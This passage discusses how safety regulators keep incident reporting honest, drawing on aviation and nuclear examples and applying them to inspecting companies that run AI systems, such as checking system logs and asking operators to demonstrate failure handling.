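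Penalties can discourage reporting in the same way. Regulators try to avoid this by having different people study mistakes and punish them, as the FAA did when it let NASA collect pilots' reports. American law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less reason to keep quiet. Britain's nuclear inspectors do not grade an operator's culture by its survey scores, so managers have less reason to coach their staff on how to answer.

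A regulator that promises not to punish people for what it learns from reports will sometimes let a careless person off, and the public may find that hard to accept after a death. Limits on the promise help, such as the FAA's exclusion of crimes and accidents. The regulator also needs ways to find deliberate violations that don't depend on confessions, such as unannounced visits and the AI system's logs.

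Inspectors influence a company's safety culture as much by what they ask for as by what they punish. If they ask for training certificates, companies will produce certificates. An inspector could instead ask an operator to show what happens when the AI system fails, which a company can prepare for only by practising how to handle failures.
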